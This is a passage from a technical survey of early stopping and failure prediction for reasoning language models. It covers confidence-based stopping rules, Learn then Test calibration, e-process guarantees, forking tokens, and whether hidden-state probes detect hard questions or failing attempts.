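| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 38.5% | 50.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22.9% | 9.7% | 18.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions), Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 6.1% | 19.2% |

The single-signal rules saved less than a fixed budget in 13 of the 15 pairings. A signal that is sometimes high for a wrong answer needs a strict threshold, which stops few traces early. LearnStop saved slightly more than the fixed budget on average, 22.7% compared with 20.5%, but the better choice depended heavily on the task.

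Fixed token budgets do well on MMLU-Pro partly because they cut short long traces that would have ended in a wrong answer anyway. They do poorly on GPQA-Diamond because the model reaches some correct answers very late, so a safe budget has to be long for every question. Many evaluations compare early exit only with full reasoning, and a simple token limit could achieve some of the savings they report.

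### Correct, settled and safe to stop

A stopping rule can try to detect at least three things: that the trial answer is correct, that it is settled (the same as the model's eventual answer), or that stopping now would not make the model miss a question it would otherwise get right. The table shows how these differ if the correct answer is 109.

| Trial answer | Eventual answer | Correct | Settled | Safe to stop |
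|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 109 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 109 | 99 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 99 | 109 | No | No | No |
| 99 | 99 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 99 | 112 | No | No | Yes |

Dong and colleagues trained LearnStop on the last column. On MMLU-Pro, where full reasoning often fails, training it on correctness instead reduced the saving with all four models, because the rule kept extending traces that would never reach the right answer. "Safe to stop" means only that more reasoning by this model would not have helped, so it doesn't tell a user whether to trust the answer.

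Confidence in a trial answer is mainly a sign that the model has settled on an answer. In 480 Nemotron traces on AIME 2024, higher confidence went with more correct answers, but it was more closely related to agreement with the final answer. In the CoDE-Stop experiments, Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence tends to rise during incorrect traces too, and that it separated correct from incorrect traces better at early steps than at late ones.

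This seems to contradict the studies of running token confidence, which found the end of a trace more informative, but the scores and comparisons differ. Ren and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, whereas the CoDE-Stop analysis averaged over different questions, so its early separation may partly reflect which questions are easy for the model.

*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict, from the hidden states at each token, whether the final answer has already appeared in the reasoning. To label the training data, a language model found where that answer first appeared in each finished trace, whether or not it was correct. The method stops the reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are positive, and it needs no trial answers.

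Average trace lengths fell by 14% to 55% across four benchmarks. On a sample of MATH-500 problems processed one at a time, Qwen3-8B's average response time fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, although the classifier slowed token generation by about 11%. When Nagle and colleagues trained the classifier on one subject and tested it on another, it often stopped later and saved less. Even a perfect classifier would keep every wrong answer the model was going to give, so the method saves computation but doesn't warn of failure.

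Zhang and colleagues' probe, by contrast, is trained to predict whether each intermediate answer is correct. That makes it more useful as a warning, but the training requires questions with known answers.

In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) used forced answers to find out how early the correct answer first appears. Among traces that ended correctly, it appeared after about a third of the reasoning steps on average. An operator couldn't use this to decide when to stop, because only someone who already knows the answer can recognise its first appearance. Their stopping rule classifies each step by type and stops when the model shifts from restating the problem and recalling definitions to verifying and concluding. It saved 20% to 50% of tokens at similar accuracy on standard benchmarks, but lost more accuracy on harder ones.

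### Training a model to predict its confidence

Models often keep reasoning long after an answer has settled. After trial-answer confidence first reached 0.95, Nemotron generated a median of 1,766 more tokens.

Hosseini and colleagues tried to reduce this with ConfSFT, which trains a model to predict its own confidence in a trial answer. They paused reasoning traces just before the word "Wait", computed this confidence, and trained the model to write it as a percentage. The targets came from the model's own probabilities, so the training did not require known correct answers. It also did not reward short reasoning.

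In use, the trained models reason normally, with no trial answers and no stopping rule. Across four models and five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, they generated 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, and average accuracy changed by −0.7 to +1.1 points. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the confidence labels among the training examples, the token savings shrank or disappeared, so the content of the labels appears to matter. It is still unclear why learning to report confidence shortens the reasoning. The method saves tokens but doesn't give an operator a score for deciding which attempts to abandon.

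### Forced answers and free continuations

A wrong trial answer early in a trace is weak evidence that the attempt will fail. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared forced trial answers with free continuations, in which the model kept reasoning from the same prefix with no added phrase. They sampled eight free continuations per prefix and counted a problem as recoverable if at least six were correct.

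After the first 10% of Qwen3-32B's traces on MATH-500, 70% of the problems were recoverable, but the forced answer was correct on only 34%. Forcing failed on 208 recoverable problems. The paper's abstract gives this as 42% of the recoverable cases, but it is 42% of all 500 problems and about 59% of the roughly 350 recoverable ones.

Some forced answers were intermediate results, like the 99 in the ages problem. Another problem was to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))) for f(x) = 2ˣ. The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value of f(f(1)). In another case, the model gave 50 instead of −50.

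The wording of the added phrase mattered, but no version closed the gap. In a test on 100 problems, 41% of Qwen3-32B's forced answers were correct with the best of five phrases and 5% with the worst. The gap shrank as the prefix grew, to about 5 points after 70% of the trace.

When Wang and Zhu had the model continue from the first 10% of its reasoning trace on solvable MATH-500 problems, it seems to have solved most of them during the continuation. This is a simpler explanation for the early part of the trace than their conclusion that the model has the answer before it can state it. Without a prefix, a majority vote over eight fresh attempts at the same problems was correct 87.6% of the time. Continuations from the 10% prefix were correct 89.0% of the time on average, only 1.4 points more. The prefix may help somewhat more than this, because a vote usually does better than an average attempt.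 But the continuations also averaged 2,276 tokens, about as many as the 2,163 that remained in the original traces.

Longer prefixes improve accuracy more. Continuations from halfway through the trace were correct 94.0% of the time, 6.4 percentage points more than the vote without a prefix. On GPQA-Diamond, the gain over fresh attempts was 1.9 points after 10% of the trace and 5.9 after half.

The paper also proposes stopping the original trace once the continuations agree. This can shorten waiting times if the continuations run in parallel, but it does not save tokens. Wang and Zhu estimate that it uses 3.1 to 5.0 times as many tokens as a single trace. Their measured continuation lengths suggest an even higher ratio for a trace that stops at the first check, since eight continuations of 2,276 tokens add up to 18,208, compared with roughly 2,400 for the original.

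The recoverability score also uses the correct answer, which an operator doesn't have. An operator can use agreement among continuations as a practical substitute, but it is less reliable. In a small test of Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, at least six of eight continuations from the 10% prefix gave the same answer on 4 of the 10 problems the model got wrong.

### The chance of stopping wrongly at least once

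Every check is another opportunity to stop too early. If a rule has a 5% chance of stopping wrongly at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in ten checks is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Neighbouring prefixes share most of their text, so real checks are not independent, and the overall error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Limiting each check to a 0.5% error rate would keep the total at or below 5% however the checks are related, but few traces would then stop early.

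Dong and colleagues instead test the whole stopping rule on questions with known answers, using a general statistical method called Learn then Test:

1. List the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the calibration questions.
2. Apply the complete rule with the first threshold to n calibration questions, and count the k questions that it loses.
3. Calculate the probability of losing k or fewer if the true loss rate were α, the highest rate the operator will accept.
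4. If this probability is at most 5%, approve the threshold and test the next one. Stop at the first failure.
5. Use the cheapest approved threshold.

Each question counts once, however many checks its trace contains, so the repeated checks need no separate correction. Stopping at the first failure also prevents the operator from trying many thresholds until one passes by luck.

With 250 calibration questions and α = 5%, a threshold is acceptable only if it loses at most six of them. If the true loss rate were 5%, the chance of six or fewer losses would be 3.1%, and the chance of seven or fewer 6.5%. With 99 questions, only one loss is acceptable. A small calibration set therefore allows only very cautious rules, even if a looser one would be safe.

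The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, but only if later questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. When Dong and colleagues applied rules from one benchmark to another, 18 of 44 transfers lost more than 5% of the questions. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought every transfer back below the limit.

### What a guarantee covers

The usefulness of an error guarantee depends on how it defines an error. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, were among the first to apply Learn then Test to reasoning traces, using linear probes on hidden states. One version of their method predicts whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped now. Another predicts whether it would give the same answer as at the end of its full budget. They point out that some questions have no safe stopping point under the first version, because the model never answers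 them correctly. The second version avoids this problem and needs no reference answers, but it only limits how often stopping early changes the answer, so the answer may still be wrong.

Thought calibration cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% on questions similar to its training data and by up to 20% on other benchmarks. In the worst case it did no better than a fixed budget.

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidence thresholds, an upper one for returning an answer and a lower one for giving up. The lower threshold rises during the trace, so the model can continue only if its confidence keeps pace. A fixed lower threshold would stop a trace only when its confidence fell, and would miss one that stayed at the same low level. An error at the upper threshold means returning a wrong answer. At the lower threshold, the error is the share of the current and remaining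 steps at which the model would have had the correct answer. If the rule gives up at step 5 of 10 and the answer would have been correct at steps 8, 9 and 10, the error is 3/6, or 0.5.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, propose CES, which needs no calibration questions. It works like a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at every check that a signal is drifting in a certain direction:

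Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜφₜ)

E is the wealth, λ is the fraction at stake and φ, which lies between −1 and 1, is the result of the bet. CES runs two such processes on one signal, typically how long the trial answer has stayed the same. The first bets that the signal is above its slow-moving average, and the second bets that the signal is falling. CES returns the current answer if the first process's wealth reaches 20, and gives up if the second's does.

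If the signal has no drift in the predicted direction, the bets cannot make money on average, so expected wealth never exceeds 1. A gambler who stops on reaching 20 has an expected wealth of at least 20 times the chance of getting there, so that chance can be at most 1/20, or 5%. By this result, known as Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole trace, however often the rule checks.

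In the second process, φ is 1 whenever the signal falls. The first bet is always zero and later bets are at most half the wealth, so the wealth after eight falls is at most 1.5⁷, or about 17.1. CES therefore needs at least nine falls before it gives up.

Lee and colleagues state that this guarantee applies to the signal, not to correctness. If a model settles on a wrong answer, that answer still becomes more stable, and CES can return it without a false alarm in the statistical sense. CES also smooths the signal before betting, which can turn one sudden drop into a series of small falls. The no-drift assumption may then fail even though the original signal has stopped moving.

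Full reasoning gave the right answer 72.6% of the time across 12 pairings of model and question set. With at most half the tokens, CES reached 57.4%, compared with 44.1% for the best version of Conformal Thinking, which used 50 calibration questions. When neither method could give up, the gap was much smaller, at 56.7% and 54.5%. Both methods lost at least 15 points of accuracy to save at least half the tokens.

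Similarly, *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) limits the chance of stopping before a measure of accumulated information is high enough, but not the chance of a wrong answer.

A betting process can test directly for success if it learns from graded traces. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises one such method, E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues introduced in 2025. After each step, E-valuator takes the scores so far and divides their probability among failed traces by their probability among successful ones. It raises an alarm if this ratio reaches 20. The chance of ever raising an alarm on a trace that would have succeeded is at most 5%, provided both probability distributions are known exactly. In practice they have to be estimated from examples, which weakens the guarantee.

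Better confidence scores can make such controls easier to use. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares three ways of training a model on competition mathematics, each followed by Learn then Test. All three kept the error rate within the set limit. The method that trains the model to give correct steps higher confidence than incorrect ones came closest to the requested accuracy and used fewer tokens than the others at similar accuracy.

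## How much of the outcome a partial answer has settled

When a model samples its tokens, the same prefix can lead to a correct answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. A stopping rule can use only the prefix, and no score computed from it can distinguish the two runs.

### The chance of success from a prefix

A prefix's chance of success is the probability that the model reaches a correct answer if it keeps sampling from that point:

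V = P(correct final answer | question and prefix)

For an empty prefix, V is the model's success rate on the question. For any prefix, V is one minus the ideal error estimate defined earlier.

Researchers estimate V by brute force. They cut a trace at a chosen point, have the model finish it K times with the usual sampling settings, and take the share of correct answers. The standard error is

√(V(1 − V) / K)

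For V = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with eight continuations and 0.125 with sixteen. The free continuations that Wang and Zhu compared with forced trial answers also measured V.

The estimate also depends on how many tokens each continuation may use. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a small model seemed to make sudden breakthroughs partway through its traces when continuations could use 1,024 reasoning tokens. With 4,096, it solved the same problems when continuing from the first 16 tokens of the trace.

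Small samples don't fully explain intermediate chances of success. The same paper reports four more attempts at each of 148 cases in which one to three of the first four had succeeded. In 58% of the cases, the new attempts again included both successes and failures.

### The highest AUROC a prefix allows

Suppose half of all prefixes succeed 80% of the time and the other half 40%. An ideal predictor would give each prefix its true chance of success. Out of 100 attempts, the first group produces 40 correct and 10 incorrect answers, and the second produces 20 correct and 30 incorrect ones. That makes 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer:

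- in 40 × 30 = 1,200 pairs, the correct answer has the higher score
- in 40 × 10 + 20 × 30 = 1,000 pairs, the scores tie
- in 20 × 10 = 200 pairs, the incorrect answer has the higher score.

Counting ties as half, AUROC is 1,700/2,400, or about 0.71. For two equally common groups with chances a and b, where a is the larger, the general formula is

AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b) / (2(a + b)(2 − a − b))

No probe or text classifier can beat this ceiling on average from the prefix alone, however much training data it has. The ceiling rises as the model writes and the prefixes differ more in V, their chance of leading to a right answer. If the same attempts later divide into prefixes with chances of 95% and 25%, the ceiling reaches an AUROC of 0.86. An early AUROC of 0.70 could therefore come from a predictor that is nearly as good as possible while the outcome is still uncertain, or from a mediocre predictor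 when the outcome is almost settled. An experimenter has to estimate V to distinguish these cases.

Under greedy decoding, the prompt fixes every later token, apart from small numerical variations between runs. The chance of success is therefore 0 or 1 from the start, and the ceiling is 1. Predicting the outcome is still hard because the model may need thousands of steps to reach its answer, while a probe applies one small calculation to a hidden state. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Afzal and colleagues, and David all used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, so their probes fell short of perfect prediction mainly because they could not compute the outcome.

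### Forking tokens

Sometimes a single token settles most of the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-3.5's answers for these forking tokens. At every position of a greedy answer, they generated 30 continuations from each alternative token with a probability of at least 5%. They weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities to get a distribution of final answers for each position.

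On one question about an actress, Robin Tunney, the correct answer, remained the most likely until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, a wrong answer. On a physics question, the model's equation worked out to 8.9, but the model gave 54% probability to starting the result with 9 and 29% to starting it with 8. It wrote 9.8. Nothing before the first digit could have shown for certain which digit the model would pick.

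A statistical test found at least one sudden change in 63% of answers to a letter-puzzle task, 43% of answers to exam questions and 27% of answers to GSM8K problems, but in no answers to a simple coin-flip task. Each figure comes from only about 30 questions. The method used roughly a million tokens per answer, so it can be used for research but not as an early warning.

Small differences in wording may matter too. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) generated ten continuations after each sentence to estimate how likely a model was to behave in a certain way, such as complying with a request it might refuse. In their example, the model complied in seven of the ten continuations after a first sentence starting with "Okay" and in four of ten after one starting with "Alright". With so few samples, that gap could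 easily be due to chance.

Probes can read some of this information from a model's hidden states without extra sampling. Those trained by Kortukov and colleagues were 64% to 91% accurate at identifying whether a behaviour was more likely than not. Probes trained only on finished answers did clearly worse on partial ones, so a detector that works on complete answers may fail earlier in the text.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) predicted the whole distribution of final answers to ten algebra questions in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* A probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B, the model that wrote the answers, had an average loss of 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match. A probe on Gemma 2 2B's hidden states for the same text had a loss of 0.19. Llama's hidden states may therefore contain information about what it will write next that is hard to extract from the text. But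 Gemma is also the smaller model, which could explain some of the difference. The test also held out tokens instead of whole questions, so neither probe was tested on a new question.

### When a trace commits to an answer

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the distribution of final answers in sixteen open models by sampling 16 continuations at every 16th token. A trace counts as committed once at least 80% of the continuations give the same answer and the share stays at or above 80% to the end. Raising the temperature delayed commitment, and models trained to follow instructions committed earlier than their base versions.

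The commitment point varied more between traces from the same model on the same task (standard deviation 0.32, as a fraction of trace length) than between models (0.16) or tasks (0.07). A fixed reading point will therefore be too early for some traces and later than necessary for others.

They also sort failures by when the correct answer was the most likely one:

| Type of failure | When the correct answer was the most likely |
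|---|---|
| Never discovered | At no point |
| Escape | At the start, but not at the end |
| Failed rescue | Only partway through |
| Stochastic miss | Still at the end, but the model sampled a wrong answer |

An ideal predictor could give a "never discovered" failure a low score from the beginning, but it would often fail to flag a stochastic miss even at the last checkpoint, because the correct answer was still the most likely outcome.

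### When mistakes first appear

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes in competition mathematics traces from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. They split each trace at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro labeled each segment as valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. A segment was invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the trace from reaching the correct answer. A failure onset was an invalid segment directly after a valid one.

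Over 85% of onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace, but that doesn't mean a predictor could catch 85% of failures by then. Incorrect traces were much longer than correct ones, mostly because of what the model wrote after the mistake, and the extra length makes the mistake fall earlier as a fraction of the trace. An error at token 3,000 is halfway through a 6,000-token trace but only 15% of the way through a 20,000-token one. Labeling an onset also requires hindsight, because whether an error prevents a correct answer depends on what the model writes next.

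Zhu and colleagues then generated several continuations from the last valid segment before each onset. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. In the others, every continuation failed even though it started before the mistake, so the chance of success was probably already low. Many of these problems may have been too hard for such a small model.

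In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured how the chance of success changes along a trace. They used the same distilled model and 131 MATH-500 questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. For each question, they cut one correct and one incorrect trace at several points and generated 32 continuations from each cut.

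| Starting point | Continuations that were correct |
|---|---|
| Question only | 50.3% |
| First 30% of an incorrect trace | 38.3% |
| First 30% of a correct trace | 70.3% |

Almost a third of the way into a failing trace, the model could still recover 38% of the time. The gap of 32 points between the last two rows also gives a rough idea of how much the prefix had settled. Correct attempts tend to pass through prefixes with a high V and incorrect ones through prefixes with a low V. For attempts at one question with success rate P, the expected gap is

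Var(V) / (P(1 − P))

The denominator is the variance of the outcome, so the gap is the share of that variance that the prefix explains. By this measure, the first 30% of a trace explained about a third of the variance in outcome between attempts. The figure is approximate because the formula assumes a cut at a fixed token count, but these traces were cut at a percentage of their final length.

If V at that point were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap would be 33 points and within-question AUROC could be at most 0.83. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, token confidence reached only 0.52 to 0.55 after 4,096 tokens, about a fifth of a typical trace. The models and questions differed, but the shortfall is large enough to suggest that token confidence misses much of what a prefix has already settled about the outcome.

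How much a mistake affects the outcome also depends on the model. After Kim and colleagues trained the model to continue from incorrect prefixes, giving it the first 30% of an incorrect trace lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points instead of 12.0.

### Where success goes out of reach

The largest study of this question is *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026). It used 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, on hard mathematics problems. The team divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and estimated V for about 60% of the steps in the incorrect traces, usually with eight continuations and sometimes with sixteen.

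They define the collapse step as the first step from which V stays at 0.1 or less for the rest of the trace. If V runs 0.5, 0.05, 0.4, 0.05, 0 over steps 0 to 4, the collapse comes at step 3. The dip at step 1 does not count because V rises again at step 2.

The team also trained a probe on the hidden states of whole traces to predict whether the final answer was correct. The table shows how often the probe gave an incorrect trace a final score of at least 0.5, which counts as a miss.

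| Incorrect traces | Share, 4B | Share, 8B | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach from the start | 56% | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| Collapsed partway | 39% | 38% | 71% | 81% |
| Still recoverable at the end | 5% | 9% | 49% | 47% |

Over all traces, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using simple features of the text. It missed hopeless traces more often than recoverable ones. Perhaps it partly measures how far the model has settled on an answer, so that a trace that still shifts between answers gets a lower score than one that has settled on a wrong answer.

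For the 8B model, the probe's score was only 0.005 lower at the collapse step than at other steps in a similar position in the trace. For the 4B model, there was no detectable difference.

Collapses came late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a length rule, which always picks the step at the same fraction of the trace. They trained the pointer probe to pick the collapse step directly and the value probe to estimate V. The next table shows how often each method came within two steps of the collapse.

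| Test | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Pointer probe, 4B, separately labelled traces | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Value probe and final-answer probe, 4B, pooled test | 31.9–38.0% | 44.6% |
| Value probe, 8B | 40.5–42.9% | 50.3% |

In the pooled test, the length rule outperformed the probes in all 20 runs, even though the value probe had been trained on many of the test traces. But averaging five pointer probes did better than the rule by 2.6 points in one version, so the hidden states seem to contain a little information beyond length. The length rule and the pointer probe both require the finished trace, so neither can give an early warning.

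Noisy labels may hide some of the signal. A prefix with a true V of 0.05 produces at least one success in eight continuations about a third of the time. One success gives an estimate of 0.125, which is above the threshold, so a lucky continuation can make the collapse appear later than it was. The team also capped continuations at 4,096 tokens, although the original traces could use about 16,000, so some problems may have looked unsolvable only because of the token limit. For about half the traces, an indexing error also made the probe read the hidden state of an earlier step instead of the final one.

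### Why an early mistake can escape early detection

Early onsets and late collapses are compatible because they are different events. A model can make an error at the start of a trace and keep a fair chance of correcting it for thousands of tokens. Until that chance is gone, even an ideal predictor can only lower its estimate that the answer will be right, not rule it out.

Once a mistake has settled the outcome, the usual signals may wrongly suggest that the answer will be right. Before GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia", its final answer was uncertain. Afterwards it was almost certain, just as it would have been after "Robin". Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that, in general, the entropy of the answer distribution does not identify which answer is gaining support. A confidence score based on entropy alone would therefore rise after either name, and telling the two cases apart requires some knowledge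 of which actress is correct.

Zhu and colleagues found that token entropy spiked when a failure began, then stayed somewhat higher in invalid segments than in valid ones. They do not report how often valid segments have equally large spikes, and Mallappa found sharp drops in token confidence in correct traces too. A spike is therefore a better reason to try another continuation than to abandon the attempt. Zhu and colleagues' method generates three short continuations after a spike and keeps the one with the lowest entropy, although this could favour a confident error.

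Subhnil and colleagues prove that no function of the prefix can always identify the collapse step if possible continuations differ in whether the chance of success recovers. In the invented sequence above, V is 0.05 at both step 1 and step 3, and only the later text shows that the dip at step 1 was temporary.

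## Whether early predictors detect hard questions or failing attempts

Most experiments on early prediction record one attempt per question, so researchers cannot tell whether a probe detects failing attempts or only hard questions. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Yigit Utku Bulut argues that researchers should assume by default that a pooled AUROC measures difficulty, unless the probe's score either beats a baseline that uses only the question or separates correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. The paper supports this with three analyses that differ greatly in strength.

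### A pre-registered test with 33 runs

Bulut had two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, solve 89 MATH problems with up to 16,384 tokens each. He set aside 17 problems for a single final test and fixed the features, the classifier and the criterion for success before running it. The question-only baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, five simple counts from the problem text, and which model was answering. The second predictor added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as the trend in entropy and how far the hidden state moved from one token to the next.

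The early signals raised AUROC from 0.828 to 0.853, with a 95% interval for the gain of −0.054 to 0.167. When the target was instead whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, they lowered AUROC from 0.875 to 0.785. Neither result met the criterion.

This is weak evidence against early signals. The main test covered only 33 runs, and its interval includes a sizeable gain. Removing the difficulty level from the baseline raised its AUROC to 0.914, which suggests that such a small test is noisy. The fifteen summaries also discard most of the hidden state, so a probe of the full state might have found more.

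### Scoring attempts without reading them

The second analysis uses 192,315 public attempts by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each attempt by the share of the other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was 0 or 1. The score still reached an AUROC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that papers report for probes on hidden states.

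This figure has a simple interpretation if every problem has exactly two attempts. For a score that is either 0 or 1,

AUROC = (1 + a − b) / 2

where a is the share of correct attempts that score 1 and b is the share of incorrect ones that do. An AUROC of 0.873 means that a − b is about 0.75. That difference is also the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between problems. Roughly three quarters of the variation in R1's success therefore came from which problem it faced, and a quarter from differences between attempts at the same problem.

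The result is not specific to mathematics. On 64 science questions from GPQA-Diamond, with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, the same score reached 0.917.

These figures show that difficulty alone could produce the published AUROCs, but they don't establish that it did. The score is also useless for choosing between attempts at the same question, because it always ranks incorrect attempts above correct ones. If nine of ten attempts are correct, each correct one scores 8/9 and the incorrect one scores 9/9.

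### The same probe across and within questions

The third analysis is the strongest because it tests one probe both across questions and within them. David's probe had reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning, with one attempt per problem. Bulut applied a closely matched method to 128 MATH problems, using another team's published set of 256 attempts per problem by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The pooled test used eight attempts per problem, and the within-question test used all 5,632 attempts at the 22 problems whose outcomes varied enough.

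| Tokens into the trace | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The probe matched David's result when comparing attempts across different questions, but it did no better than chance when comparing attempts at the same question. At four tokens, the interval for the same-question figure is 0.466 to 0.527, so any average advantage over chance at that point must be slight.

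The pooled figure also drops quickly. Bulut attributes this to the probe reading only the last four tokens, whose hidden states contain less information about the question the further they are from the prompt. David's results do not show this drop. His probe led a combination of entropy and length by 0.39 after 32 tokens, which implies an AUROC far above 0.561. The reconstruction therefore reproduces David's result at four tokens but not his later ones. David used a different model, and his 512-token limit may have kept the later figures high.

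Training a probe on many questions may not teach it to separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what remained. Its within-question AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and between 0.52 and 0.54 later.

When Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, three showed a strong signal, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. These three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they barely affect an average weighted by failures. In two of them, failed attempts were a quarter to a sixth as long as successful ones because the model answered with hardly any reasoning. Bulut ran these checks after the main analysis, so they need repeating on new data. Kirin's probe, which ranked 74% of within-question pairs correctly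 on a logic task, also seems to have picked out attempts that would answer too soon.

### What fresh attempts show about token limits

Bulut measured the effect of token limits with restart curves, which show how often fresh attempts at a problem succeed under limits of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. He counted a problem as solved if at least three of four attempts were correct, and left out problems that a model could solve almost immediately.

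As the token limit rose, Ministral-3 went from solving 0% of the problems to 19%, 45% and 79%, while Gemma-4 stayed at 10% to 12%. Both models failed on nearly every problem at the lowest limit, Ministral mostly because it ran out of tokens and Gemma mostly because the problems were too hard for it.

Restart curves also show what a prefix is worth. For a prefix of t tokens and continuations of up to B more,

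advantage = success rate from the prefix − success rate of fresh attempts with t + B tokens

A prefix of 3,072 tokens followed by up to 1,024 more is thus compared with a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens. Of 178 combinations of problem and model, Bulut found only one in which a prefix made success likely, beat a fresh start by at least 50 points, and led to an answer that fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens did not usually reach. Most other apparent breakthroughs occurred when the remaining work first fit within the continuation's token limit.

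Continuing from a prefix still saves work. In all nine cases with exactly matched limits, Ministral did better continuing from its own prefix than starting fresh, by a median of 31 points. The comparison favours the prefix, since Bulut selected traces whose late continuations had usually succeeded. But in 11 of 13 such cases, fresh attempts with 8,192 tokens also succeeded at least three quarters of the time. A long prefix is mostly progress that another attempt could repeat by using more tokens. Abandoning it wastes tokens if the model only needs a higher limit to finish, but saves them if the model can't solve the problem.

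### Visible features and exact labels

Besides a question-only baseline, researchers can use a control based only on what a reader can see in the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions from logical premises, then compared probes with ten features of the finished text, such as its length, format and completeness.

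With answers graded by keyword match, the visible features reached an AUROC of 0.870 on transfer tests and the probe reached 0.856. Two stronger language models then regraded the answers, and the share judged strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With the new labels, the visible features clearly outperformed the probe on the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.947 compared with 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognise without access to hidden states.

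The keyword labels also made the probe's result misleading. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and format, and hidden states reflect both, so a probe can predict the label without detecting any error in the logic. Testing on new questions does not reveal the problem, because the same relationship holds there.

Even before the answer began, four features describing the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe on transfer tests.

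Probes did better in a second design, which removed these shortcuts. The model saw premises and a candidate conclusion, and had to reply YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed from the premises, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by one edit. Each set of premises appeared with both a valid and an invalid conclusion, so a probe could not infer the label from how hard the premises were.

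Qwen3-0.6B replied YES every time, so its replies did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, but a probe tested on new logical structures did so with an AUROC of 0.964. Much of this information was also present in the model's output logits. The difference between the logits for YES and NO gave an AUROC of 0.887 without any training, and shifting the cut-off between the two replies raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe was only slightly better than the logit difference, with an AUROC of 0.989 compared with 0.980.

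Some of the probe's success came from the wording of the conclusions, since a probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed. But on edits that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, it scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model had done some of the logic. This is good evidence that hidden states can encode a verdict that the model doesn't give. Because the prompt already contains the statement to judge, the result isn't evidence of early prediction during reasoning.

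### Predicting a refusal is easier than predicting an error

Similar controls can be applied to probes that read only the prompt. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) wrote 784 factual questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Without the obscure questions, the questions answered wrongly would be nearly the same as those about recent events, and a probe could succeed by detecting the year in the question. Kazei compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used only the question's words, simple text features, topic and expected difficulty.

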